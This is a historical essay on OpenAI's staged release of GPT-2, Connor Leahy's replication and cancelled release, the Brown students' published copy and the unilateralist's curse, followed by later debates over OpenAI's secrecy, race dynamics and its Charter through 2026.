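Lowe gave a fuller account of the accusation that OpenAI wanted publicity than most people who believed it. According to this theory, OpenAI knew that journalists like stories about dangerous AI and withheld GPT-2 to get them. The stories made OpenAI better known and its safety work seem more necessary, which could also bring the non-profit more donations. Lowe had interned at OpenAI in 2017 and knew many of the staff, so he found it easy to believe that they meant what they said, but he admitted that outsiders could not be sure.

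Much of the evidence fits either explanation. A laboratory would show its most striking samples to reporters whether it wanted attention or wanted to change other people's habits, since nobody can adopt a norm they have never heard of. Zelikman openly defended the publicity. He thought that a fixed delay would have put less pressure on legislators, that a promise to release the model once the laws were better would have sounded like a threat, and that simply refusing was more effective. OpenAI's careful statements of uncertainty don't settle the matter either, because a laboratory with either motive could easily have made them.

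OpenAI's actions when it had little attention to gain are more informative. Shevlane's interviewees remembered worrying about the model during 2018, long before there was anything to announce, although they told him this after the controversy. OpenAI also kept studying misuse and detection for nine months, when it could have stopped once the headlines appeared. Withholding the model also annoyed AI researchers, the people OpenAI most needed to hire. Sutskever had told Musk in 2016 that sharing everything helped with recruitment, so OpenAI was giving up something he valued.

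Crootof considered a different kind of insincerity, in which a laboratory exaggerates a danger to keep valuable secrets. She thought it would help if laboratories were open about a system's abilities and their reasons for withholding it, because other people could then judge whether the reasons were credible and criticise those that failed "the laugh test". GPT-2 does not look like a case of this insincerity, because OpenAI published a paper explaining its method, which a company trying to keep that method from competitors would not have done.

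The evidence against OpenAI is that it announced the danger before studying it properly, as one of its own policy staff recognized in April. A laboratory concerned only with misuse could have studied the danger before saying anything. But OpenAI's staff also wanted to influence other laboratories before Google released something similar.

The decision was both a precaution and a publicity campaign. The academics' claim that OpenAI had no reason except hype is hard to reconcile with the private worry beforehand and the months of work afterwards. But Clark himself said that OpenAI led with the danger to interest the press, and OpenAI benefited from the coverage whether or not it meant to. Its critics could fairly say that it used one model of uncertain danger to make a point about all such models, and that most newspaper readers heard only about that one model. Lowe concluded that even if OpenAI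 had acted mainly out of greed or a wish for attention, the questions it raised deserved serious answers.

Clark, by then at Anthropic, returned to the decision in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch now cost around $20, and quoted Clark comparing predictions about AI with bets on the stock market, where an investor may be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. In a longer extract, which a reader posted as *GPT2 Five Years On*, Clark warned against policies that depend on one very confident view of the risk. He had become wary of requiring licences to develop AI and of making it harder to release large open models. He still stood by the GPT-2 announcement's recommendation that governments monitor how AI's abilities and effects were changing, and had spent much of the time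 since trying to persuade them to do it.

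## The student who copied GPT-2 and decided not to release it

In June 2019, Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, defended OpenAI's decision in a conversation with Connor Leahy, a student who believed he had copied the full GPT-2. Leahy had announced a date for putting his copy online, and talking to OpenAI's staff had not changed his plan. Shlegeris persuaded him not to release it, although Leahy still doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous.

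### A copy made on free computers

Leahy was studying computer science at the Technical University of Munich and had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. On 6 June Leahy (2019) published a long essay, *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*, and a shorter technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. In the technical post he explained how he had trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters as an undergraduate with no funding. Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud lent researchers specialised processors for free, and when Leahy told the programme's staff he needed more computing power, they usually gave it to him. He eventually trained the model for about a week on a cluster that he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's.

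Leahy estimated that he spent about 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 on collecting the training text, testing his code and running experiments. Howard had estimated that a copy would cost about $100,000. Leahy's computing was also expensive, but Google paid for it, so the cost of a copy did not reliably indicate who could make one.

OpenAI had withheld its training code and dataset, so Leahy had to guess at what was missing. He gathered his own web pages from links on Reddit. He was unsure how OpenAI had set the learning rate, which controls how much each correction changes the model's weights. He also used a different training algorithm because OpenAI's needed more memory than his processors had.

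Leahy had already put two smaller models online, one of them slightly larger than any model OpenAI had released by then. He said he would release the full copy on 1 July, "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

### A week of arguments

In his essay of about 11,000 words, Leahy argued that a program like GPT-2 might push people into dealing better with misinformation online, which resembles Zhang's argument that publicity is the best defence against a deceptive technology. Leahy also thought that automatic detectors would leave the underlying problem in place, because people who rely on them to recognise fakes have only moved their trust from their own judgement to a machine. He opened the essay by asking readers to show him where he was wrong.

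Leahy later said he had read every comment, email and message he received. Many, perhaps most, of the people who wrote to him fully supported the release. OpenAI contacted him almost at once, and he talked for about an hour with Clark, Radford and their colleague Jeff Wu. He learned that OpenAI had debated its decision more than its announcement suggested, and Clark told him about the model's possible dangers and how governments and intelligence agencies work. Leahy was grateful for their openness and found the conversation reassuring, but he still wasn't convinced that he should hold the model back.

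Leahy then talked to Shlegeris. On 13 June, a week after announcing the release, he called it off in an essay titled *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. He still stood by most of what he had written the week before.

### The argument from precedent

After talking to Shlegeris, Leahy reached a view that hardly depends on GPT-2. He thought that somebody will eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers need to have accepted safety norms before then. They should therefore respect one another's safety concerns now and not punish anyone for delaying a release, even if the concerns turn out to be mistaken.

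Leahy argued that a researcher's career or a company's market share can depend on publishing first. If researchers also expect ridicule for pausing to check whether something is safe, fewer of them will pause, and he feared "a race to the bottom in terms of safety precautions". This is the AI-risk critics' old worry about race dynamics, applied to publication. Leahy and Shlegeris therefore defended OpenAI's step for a reason much closer to those critics' own concerns than the spam and fake news OpenAI had cited were.

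OpenAI's policy staff had a similar idea. In August, Clark told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that researchers who built AGI would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. But OpenAI was practising on its own model, while Leahy had to give up his project out of respect for a judgement he thought was probably wrong.

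This is the clearest case of an AI-risk researcher defending what OpenAI had done with GPT-2, but the defence only supports treating OpenAI's concern as a reason for others to hold back. Someone could accept it and still think that OpenAI had misjudged the danger or presented it badly to the press. They could also agree with everything Hoffman had said about OpenAI starting a race with DeepMind.

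The argument also does not explain which concerns deserve this respect. A laboratory could claim a safety concern to stop others from copying a profitable product, and a norm of deferring to such claims would help it. Crootof's suggestion that laboratories give reasons others can examine would reduce this risk. But Leahy examined OpenAI's reasons, remained doubtful and deferred anyway, so on his view a concern can deserve respect without being convincing. Some concerns must still be too weak to deserve it, and he did not say how to identify them.

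It is also unclear how long people should defer. Some AI-risk writers now worry about waiting too long. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post, tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training it. According to the post, most people's values favour public deployment, partly because delay can concentrate power. The exception is people who focus narrowly on misuse over the following weeks or months. Concentration of power was a much smaller concern in 2019, since OpenAI could have gained little power by keeping GPT-2 to itself.

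### Why one release is enough

Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, linked to Leahy's second essay and welcomed the decision as an escape from the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic person decides for all of them, so the step is taken too often.

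Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that *N* groups are each able to release it. Each group has a probability *p* of wrongly judging the release to be safe, independently of the others. The probability that all the groups hold back is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the probability that at least one releases the model is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If each group has a 10% chance of error, the chance of a release is about 41% with five groups, 65% with ten, and 88% with twenty.

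Nobody in this example is selfish or reckless, and the groups are no more likely to overrate a release than to underrate it. But the calculation assumes their mistakes are independent. Groups that have read the same papers and heard the same arguments will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that at least one of them releases the model.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a group should ask what it would mean if it were the only one in favour. If nine others have considered the same question and held back, the tenth has probably overestimated the benefits. In one version of their model, if there is only one group, it should go ahead whenever it expects any benefit. If there are four, each should act only if the expected benefit is at least as large as the typical error in its estimates.

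People can rarely do such calculations for real decisions, so Bostrom and colleagues also propose a simpler rule, "comply in action, defy in thought". Someone who follows it accepts the group's decision but can still believe the others are wrong. Leahy did much the same when he cancelled the release but kept most of his opinions about GPT-2.

A norm like this does a lot of good if everyone follows it. If it cuts each group's chance of a wrongful release from 10% to 1%, the chance that at least one of the ten releases the model falls from 65% to just under 10%. But if two of the ten ignore the norm, the chance is about 25%.

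The norm can also make people too cautious. Suppose instead that the release would be beneficial, and that each of the ten groups has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. If they all defer to any group that objects, they have a 65% chance of wrongly withholding the model. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse in reverse. One of their remedies is a majority vote, which guards against both mistakes. With the same figures, the chance that six or more groups make the same mistake is about one in 7,000. Respecting every safety concern is closer to giving each group a veto, which makes sense only if a wrongful release would do much more harm than a wrongful delay.

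Bostrom and colleagues admit that people who defied their peers have often done good. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. But they say people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also think modern science rewards originality so strongly that scientists may have little reluctance left to act alone.

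They also describe how a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for continuing the work. Leahy, by contrast, was deferring to one laboratory, which had not consulted the others or told anyone when it would release the full model.

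### Whether the decision meant anything

On the day he cancelled the release, Leahy also published *Addendum*, a short post reporting that his copy was far weaker than GPT-2. OpenAI had helped him test it. On the LAMBADA test of word prediction, where a lower score is better, the copy scored 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. The copy also did worse than the best program before GPT-2, which had scored just under 100.

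He had assumed that his copy would be about as good as OpenAI's model because he had the same amount of hardware and his code was close to OpenAI's paper. His tests had been faulty, partly because he had let training text get into them. He now doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the small model OpenAI had released in February. He thought he could easily fix the copy but decided not to try. He still wouldn't release it, because somebody might save computing power by training it further, and because a release would undermine what he was saying about norms.

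One LessWrong reader concluded that the decision was "purely symbolic". The reader thought Leahy must have been embarrassed to announce something important and then discover that it didn't work. In the reader's view, a principled refusal to publish was the most flattering way out, whether or not Leahy was aware of that motive. Pace conceded that he had formed most of his opinion while he thought the copy was as good as the original, and he agreed that the model's weakness made releasing it less attractive. He also found a comment in which Leahy accepted that the gesture was symbolic.

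A symbolic refusal can still help establish a norm, because other people may see and copy it. But it is weak evidence that people would follow the norm when it mattered. Leahy gave up very little in the end, and his two posts of 13 June don't show whether he would have made the same choice with a model as good as OpenAI's.

The reader also thought that Leahy had changed his mind because important people had made him feel valued. Pace pointed out that an hour with friendly people from a famous laboratory had not been enough to change the decision. Leahy had also invited arguments from everyone, and Pace found his reasons on both sides clear and thoughtful. The reader then claimed only that Leahy would have ignored the same argument from an abusive anonymous stranger. Pace doubted even this, because Leahy had given serious answers to plenty of sarcastic comments. Pace had the stronger argument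 about Leahy's motives. The reader's narrower claim is still a useful reminder that a laboratory should treat outsiders politely if it wants them to respect its concerns, and OpenAI seems to have done so with Leahy.

Another reader objected that Leahy looked like he was issuing an ultimatum by announcing a date in public. The reader argued that a cooperative person would have emailed OpenAI privately, waited a few days for a reply and published only if they could not agree. Pace replied that private talks would probably have failed, because talking to OpenAI had not changed Leahy's mind and Shlegeris would not have known to contact him. Shlegeris confirmed this when Pace asked him. The reader answered that Leahy couldn't have foreseen any of this and could have gone public later.

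The reader was right that Leahy could easily have written to OpenAI first. But he gave everyone more than three weeks to object before he planned to do anything irreversible. Pace was happy with the outcome because Leahy had publicly declined to break a new norm even though he still thought it was unnecessary in this case.

### The students who released theirs

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made a better copy and published it in August. *OpenGPT-2* estimated that training the model would cost about $50,000 at commercial prices. Like Leahy, they used free computing from Google, and they noted that Google had not endorsed their views. Their model scored about as well as OpenAI's on most test texts.

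They argued that OpenAI's strategy could work only if models like GPT-2 were hard to copy. They had copied it with no previous experience of language modelling, so many other people could too. Gokaslan said that even a high school student could probably do it with some guidance. They also thought their model would add little danger, because OpenAI had just released the 774-million-parameter version and reported that readers found its fake news about as credible as the full model's.

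Their positive reason for publishing was to help research on countermeasures. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed this research more than it prevented copying, because large language models were the best tools for recognising text that such models had written. Grover's developers had found evidence for this. But when Solaiman and colleagues built their better detector for the November report, they got higher accuracy from a model that cannot write text than from a version of GPT-2 of the same size. Researchers could also train detectors on the samples OpenAI had published in May, so the case for releasing the full model as a defence was weaker than Cohen suggested.

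The Brown students had tried several times without success to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions, whereas OpenAI had contacted Leahy almost immediately after he announced a release date. The students were not asking whether they should publish, so the cases aren't quite parallel, but their experience gives some support to Pace's view that a private message might have achieved little.

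The release shows how the unilateralist's curse works in practice, because one group's decision to publish made the other groups' restraint irrelevant. When OpenAI published its August report, it knew of more than five groups that had made full-size copies, none of which had released one. The Brown students released theirs within days. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, some of the other groups had chosen a staged release, so they may have disagreed with the students only about timing. Nobody has shown that the students were wrong, and their release may have been harmless. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

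Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar case from the late 1970s, when staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. Only four governments are thought to have known the secret. The staff believed that nuclear secrecy kept policy in the hands of a small elite, and that breaking it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. The Brown students also published partly to show that secrecy was futile, though far less was at stake.

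### How long withholding can work

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February, Leahy's attempt to copy it failed in June, and the Brown students succeeded in August. Leahy had comparable hardware and OpenAI's paper, but his model was several times worse, so the details OpenAI withheld did slow him down. The Brown students avoided much of this difficulty by adapting code that the Grover researchers had written for a similar model, and they hardly needed to change its settings. Withholding a laboratory's code therefore delays others only until someone else shares code that works nearly as well.

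OpenAI couldn't tell how soon others would have their own copies of GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they had been largely unable to find out how far these copies had progressed, because researchers usually keep their work private until they publish. They recommended better channels of communication between laboratories. Without these, a laboratory may keep withholding a model after others have released an equivalent, or release it early because it wrongly believes a copy is about to appear.

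OpenAI acknowledged in November that other developers had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its plan so that the community would have "a test case of a full staged release process". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, had told MIT Technology Review in August that a staged release wasn't particularly useful for something so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent for later projects.

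Copying also became much cheaper. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, described how Karpathy's code could train the smallest GPT-2 in an hour and a half on a single server. The full model, with about twelve times as many parameters, would cost more, but far less than it did in 2019. Withholding a model whose method is public can therefore delay its spread by months, and perhaps longer if few groups can afford to copy it. To gain more time, a laboratory would also have to keep the method secret, or persuade every group that could copy the model not to release a copy.

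The Brown students' imitation of OpenAI's dataset outlasted their model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reported that people were still downloading the dataset almost 500,000 times a month. Leahy did not consistently support secrecy afterwards. Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI* recounts that he helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that works to open-source AI research, and later Conjecture, an AI safety company. Conjecture planned to keep its models private by default.

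## How critics reread both moves as OpenAI closed its research, 2020–2023

OpenAI had published GPT-2's method, and others copied the model within months. But it sold access to GPT-3 without releasing the weights, and in 2023 it announced GPT-4 without explaining how it had built the model. These decisions fitted the Charter's forecast that OpenAI would publish less. They were also good for business, so people looked again at what OpenAI had meant by the Charter in 2018 and the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019.

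### From withheld weights to withheld methods

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and the paper described its design and training data in some detail. In June OpenAI began offering access through an API. Customers never had the weights, because they sent text to OpenAI's computers, which ran the model and returned a continuation.

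Shevlane made this interface the second of his three case studies, after the staged release of GPT-2. He called both knowledge-control regimes, a term from Stephen Hilgartner's 2017 book on the Human Genome Project for arrangements that determine who may see, use or pass on a piece of knowledge. In ordinary AI research, he wrote, nobody owns the ideas in a published paper. Researchers can ask for a citation, but they can't control what other people do with their work. OpenAI likewise couldn't control how people used each version of GPT-2 once it was online. The interface let OpenAI monitor how customers used GPT-3, choose which uses to allow, and cut off anyone who misused it.

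OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to the model instead of releasing it: the revenue would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model, and OpenAI could respond more easily to misuse. Outsiders could not tell which reason had decided it.

In March 2023 OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 that omitted the model's size, design, data and training method, as well as the hardware and computing power used. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at that point, though he expected safety to become more important. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

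| Model | Method | Weights | How outsiders could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Published | Released over nine months | By downloading it |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Published | Withheld | Through a paid interface |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Withheld | Withheld | Through a subscription or a paid interface |

Withholding the finished GPT-2 had hindered spammers more than rival laboratories. With GPT-4, OpenAI sold access to the finished model but withheld the method, which mainly hindered rivals. Bostrom's argument could justify this, but only if OpenAI used the resulting lead to improve safety. OpenAI said it spent more than six months after training GPT-4 working to make it safer, which is some evidence that it did so. But during those months it launched ChatGPT, whose success gave every competitor a reason to hurry.

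A commercial motive doesn't prove the safety motive was false. Sutskever had expected OpenAI to become less open since 2016, long before it had a product to protect. But a company with no interest in safety would also have kept GPT-4's method secret, so the secrecy is poor evidence that OpenAI was following its Charter. Its decision to withhold GPT-2, which brought in no revenue, is better evidence.

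### Hao's report on OpenAI's image

Karen Hao questioned OpenAI's motives in MIT Technology Review in February 2020, before GPT-3 appeared. She spent three days at OpenAI's office and drew on nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and other experts. Many of the current and former employees insisted on anonymity because OpenAI had not authorised them to speak or because they feared retaliation. Hao concluded that competition and the need for money had eroded OpenAI's founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. She described OpenAI as "obsessed with maintaining secrecy, protecting its image" and keeping its employees loyal.

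Her findings about the Charter suggest that staff took it seriously and that it was more than publicity. The Next Web, summarising the article, said the Charter had acquired a quasi-religious quality, and employees' pay was linked to it. But requiring everyone to revere a text is also a good way to keep them loyal, and loyalty to the Charter could become loyalty to the managers who interpreted it.

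Hao quoted Britt Paris, a Rutgers professor who studied disinformation, on GPT-2. Paris thought OpenAI seemed to be exploiting panic about AI. *OpenAI Under Fire*, another summary of the article, also reported the charge that OpenAI had overdramatised the model by withholding it. Critics were just as suspicious of the company OpenAI set up in 2019, which capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment. They called the cap a ploy to raise expectations.

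Hao had also seen an internal document in which OpenAI's policy team planned to treat machine-learning researchers as an audience for its communications and to antagonise them only on purpose. This shows that OpenAI was managing its image after the backlash. The original worry about GPT-2 may still have been sincere, since a laboratory that really wanted other researchers to change their publication norms would also have needed their goodwill.

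The article divided people in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can and often worry about AI. In the thread *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review* on the movement's forum, several thought it was unfair. One cited the AI researcher Rao Kambhampati, a past critic of OpenAI, who thought the article had the tone of a hit piece but no revelation to justify it.

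Another contributor found the tone too harsh but two of the criticisms reasonable. The contributor said that people will expect an organisation called OpenAI to be open, and that most of them won't know the Charter says otherwise. The contributor also agreed with the decision not to release GPT-2 immediately, but disliked how OpenAI had announced it, as though the model were too dangerous and powerful for anyone else to have. The contributor thought that a laboratory that provokes such hostility from researchers will not become their trusted authority on safety. A third person replied that people accuse DeepMind, IBM and the whole field of hype, though that doesn't clear OpenAI of it.

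Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, responded to Hao's article by calling for transparency and regulation. According to Inverse's *OpenAI's idealism was no match for capitalism*, he also said his confidence in Dario Amodei, OpenAI's research director, was "not high" on safety. He was combining criticism of OpenAI's openness with criticism of its safety. Hao mainly complained that OpenAI had abandoned its openness, but many AI-risk critics had never wanted that openness and worried more about what OpenAI was still telling its rivals.

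### What rivals learned without the weights

LessWrong users argued in August 2020 and October 2021 over whether OpenAI had made an AI catastrophe more likely. Some thought it had, mainly by showing everyone else what to build, which withholding the weights could not undo.

One participant pointed out that the technology behind the GPT models was now public knowledge, along with scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model improves as its developer adds parameters, data and computing power. A rival who knows these patterns can estimate what a larger model will achieve. The participant thought this knowledge was attracting new developers and investment to the field. Safety researchers would then have less time before AI became dangerous, and more groups would have to agree to slow down. The participant accepted that this would presumably have happened eventually, but thought OpenAI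 had made it happen sooner.

Suppose a rival would need two years to become convinced that a very large language model was worth building, and another six months to build one. If OpenAI announces that its model works but keeps the weights, the rival can skip the two years. Releasing the weights as well would save it only the remaining six months. The announcement matters less if the rival was about to make the same discovery anyway.

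One participant in the same discussion objected that openness could reduce the pressure to race. A laboratory that doesn't know how far its rivals have got will assume the worst and hurry. If they always publish, it knows it can catch up within weeks or months, so it can take time to work on safety. The participant compared this with arms control, in which Russia and the United States inspected each other's weapons, and argued that laboratories needed to build trust long before AGI was close, because those that would not trust one another with GPT-3 would never trust one another with AGI.

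The first participant replied that the leading laboratories could share information privately with each other when AGI was close, and that publishing it earlier would bring in more competitors. The participant added that withholding GPT-3's weights from the public didn't mean OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, only that there was at least one person somewhere it didn't trust. This is a good answer about the weights but a less convincing one about trust, since OpenAI and DeepMind would still have had to start sharing privately at some point, which competition law makes difficult.

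OpenAI's own staff supplied some of the best evidence that publicity had sped up its rivals. In August 2022 Jacob Hilton, a researcher there, wrote that GPT-3 and its interface had greatly increased the attention paid to large language models and created something of a competitive spirit around them. He didn't think OpenAI had predicted this, and thought it would have been hard but not impossible to do so. A former employee who replied to him believed that OpenAI had meaningfully accelerated AI without adequately considering the downsides. Some colleagues who cared about safety had objected to decisions that sped up AI, and these disputes contributed to many departures.

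The former employee also described an argument for moving quickly that was common in OpenAI's early days. If researchers develop AI slowly, computers will become cheaper and more plentiful, and somebody who finally finds the right method could scale it up very suddenly. Building AI earlier, when computing is expensive, might make progress more gradual. The former employee thought this effect was real, and larger than the benefit of the extra safety work that a few more years would have allowed. But other harms of speed seemed larger still to the former employee, including the loss of time for the safety community to grow.

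Another participant in that discussion thought nearly all the acceleration came from training larger models and from products that bring in money, hype and further investment. If so, OpenAI did little to slow the race by replacing published weights with paid access. Paid access gave it better control over misuse, but also showed investors that language models could make money.

It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI caused. In the same discussion, a reader who had been worried about WebGPT, OpenAI's project to connect a language model to a search engine, discovered that Facebook had published similar work six months earlier.

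### Why critics kept some objections private

LessWrong users also disagreed about whether to discuss OpenAI's effect on risk in public. One said that people who did so didn't know enough about OpenAI's plans or incentives to give useful advice. This user preferred private conversations, arguing that public criticism could do harm because many of OpenAI's staff came from the same community, would feel that their friends were plotting against them, and might stop listening.

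Another person had once acted as if a benevolent group of insiders was deciding which conversations would help, but no longer believed in such a group. This person now wanted to reason in public, because private discussions left no record that people in different organisations could return to. Some people had signed agreements not to disparage OpenAI, and a reader of Hilton's post worried that these agreements might be keeping well-informed critics silent.

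Some of the well-known critics who were silent in 2018 and 2019 may likewise have thought that saying nothing would preserve their influence.

### What Hilton thought outsiders misread

Hilton wrote his post to correct mistaken impressions of OpenAI. Altman and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, reviewed a draft, but he said the views were his own. He listed the belief that OpenAI didn't understand the risks of race dynamics as a misconception, and quoted the assist clause as evidence that it did. He also rejected the idea that OpenAI's leaders dismissed existential risk. He thought they understood the case for concern and disagreed with outsiders mainly over facts, since they expected AI to advance more gradually and alignment to be easier to solve by experiment.

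Readers objected that he was answering a weaker criticism than the one people made. One had never heard anybody claim that OpenAI was unaware of race dynamics, only that it made them worse despite knowing about them. A clause in the charter could show that OpenAI knew of the danger, but not that it acted on it. Another reader thought promising to stop at the last minute was a lot better than nothing, but was confused about why the same understanding didn't affect OpenAI's earlier decisions.

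Hilton also gave staffing figures, which the Charter had left out. He estimated that around 100 of OpenAI's researchers worked on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy, and he thought alignment should get more than its roughly one-fifth share. A critic in the comments put safety work nearer to ten full-time researchers, or about 7%. They differed largely over what to count. For example, OpenAI had trained a model called InstructGPT to follow users' instructions, which some people considered alignment research and this critic considered a way to make a product more useful.

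In two further replies from 2022, AI-risk critics still found OpenAI too open. One complained that it kept publishing "the blueprints" for more powerful models while claiming to fear that bad actors would get there first. This reader said that a scientist who joined the Manhattan Project for fear of a German atomic bomb would not have sent centrifuge designs to Germany. The other asked why OpenAI, if it thought openness was dangerous, didn't change its name, as the companies behind Google and Facebook had done. Seven months later, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's blueprints without changing its name.

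### Alexander and Soares on the plan for AGI

In February 2023 Altman published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which he promised that OpenAI would become more cautious as its systems approached AGI and repeated that the Charter had a clause about assisting others. Alexander and Soares responded in the next few days, shortly before the GPT-4 report.

Alexander asked his readers to imagine the oil company ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. They might admire the statement and still ask why the company was pumping oil in the meantime. OpenAI likewise promised to be careful later, but it neither apologised for its past work nor planned to slow down now.

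Alexander answered the objection that today's chatbots are harmless by arguing that each advance leaves less time for alignment research. Forecasters had recently expected superintelligence around 2043, twenty years away. After OpenAI's successes they changed the date to 2031, only eight years away, although Alexander suspected they had overreacted. He also thought OpenAI's founding had destroyed the best earlier plan for avoiding a race, which was to let DeepMind go slowly and get everything right. Hoffman had made a similar complaint in 2017.

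One commenter rejected the comparison with oil because burning oil does harm from the start, while AI research becomes dangerous only later. On this view, OpenAI could carry on now and plan to change later without contradicting itself. The commenter still agreed that research was using up time. Another commenter thought that nobody else would slow down if OpenAI did, and that at least one company near the front ought to care about alignment.

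Alexander gave the closest reading of the assist clause of any AI-risk critic who had objected to OpenAI from the beginning. He called it a great start, then asked who would decide whether a project had a better-than-even chance, what counted as AGI, and which projects were value-aligned and safety-conscious. He wanted OpenAI to specify exactly what would trigger the pledge and what it would then do, so that it couldn't change the conditions later. But he thought critics should thank OpenAI for its commitments and try to hold it to them. In 2015 he had hoped OpenAI would have a process for deciding what not to share. By 2023 OpenAI was sharing much less, and his main complaint was about its speed.

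Soares had seen a draft of Altman's statement, and he published his comments on it with blunter additions. He told Altman it was "really cool" of OpenAI to have the assist clause, but did not ask about its terms. He warned that his praise for particular sentences did not mean he thought OpenAI had absorbed them. He believed OpenAI was on course to "get everyone killed", and wrote that only actions mattered in the end.

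Soares favoured more secrecy than OpenAI did. He wanted laboratories to be able to say that they were doing AGI research behind closed doors because they didn't think others would use it wisely. Altman had written that access to AGI should be widely and fairly shared. Soares thought this might be right once the dangerous period was over, but he compared doing it in the short term to putting a nuclear bomb in every household. Altman's final version said that it was important to share information about progress with the public. Soares found this emphasis odd, because anyone who followed the subject could already learn that a few engineers were gambling with everybody's future.

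Secrecy alone would not have satisfied Soares. OpenAI argued that releasing a series of weaker systems would let society adapt and avoid a situation where it had only one chance to get AGI right. Soares expected a sharper change that such releases would do little to smooth out. He suspected that the policy was a rationalisation for continuing enjoyable work on capabilities. He thought that if that work stopped, researchers would still have many years of alignment research to catch up on. The final statement included a new sentence about the need for safety to progress faster relative to capabilities, but Soares thought Altman had adjusted his wording to admit more points of view without really engaging with the arguments.

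### Critch's defence of the Charter

Andrew Critch, who had worked at MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, disagreed with much of this in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). He believed OpenAI had on balance reduced the risk from AI, even though he put humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty years at around 20% and had signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

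His main reason was its products, which were useful enough to attract attention and unreliable enough to show what could go wrong, so people could discuss AI's dangers in concrete terms. The publicity around ChatGPT alerted competitors, but also voters and legislators, who Critch thought had to understand the danger before they would regulate it. Soares was much less hopeful that people would learn what they needed from weak systems.

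Critch had also found OpenAI predictable. He sympathised with people who had expected it to give either more or less access to its models than it did, but its announcements had led him to expect roughly what happened. He liked the Charter because it "creates tremendous pressure on them from their staff and the public". On this view, a promise that no court will enforce can still matter, because employees and outsiders can quote it when the company breaks it. He feared that critics were focusing on OpenAI because it said and released so much, and that this would teach other companies to say less.

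This is a fair description of how critics had used the Charter. Alexander could ask what would trigger the assist clause only because OpenAI had published it. But the pressure depends on what the staff want and on who can overrule them. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. They had great power over OpenAI but did not use it to enforce the Charter's pledges. The history of the assist clause is also discouraging. According to Tech Brew's 2026 summary of a New Yorker investigation, Amodei, whose commitment to safety Musk had doubted, had argued for the clause inside OpenAI. He made it his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, but found as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any merger under the clause.

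Critch blamed Microsoft for much of what worried him about AI products. He wanted regulators to ban it from training large models, and hoped more responsible investors would buy OpenAI back from Microsoft. One reader replied that Microsoft could act as it did because OpenAI had chosen it as a partner, and that people could have predicted this.

### OpenAI's own account of GPT-2

In a 2025 document on safety, OpenAI reinterpreted its handling of GPT-2 by contrasting two views of how AGI might arrive. If AGI comes as a sudden jump, a laboratory should treat today's systems "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2 this way. It now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe.

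Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and had since left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*, he insisted that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared what it learned along the way, so it was already doing what it now presented as a new approach.

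Brundage's description fits the releases from May to November 2019, when OpenAI and its partners studied each version before releasing the next. OpenAI's description fits the original announcement better, since staff had told Shevlane that they were partly practising for more dangerous systems. But Brundage also worried about the lesson OpenAI was drawing. He thought the document made concern about a new model look alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, which OpenAI did not have when it withheld GPT-2.

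## The pledge to stop competing in 2026

On 26 April 2026 Altman published five principles for OpenAI's work. They did not include the pledge to stop competing with a careful rival, and some commentators concluded that OpenAI had dropped it. In the same year an essayist argued that OpenAI already had to honour the pledge.

### Five principles without the assist clause

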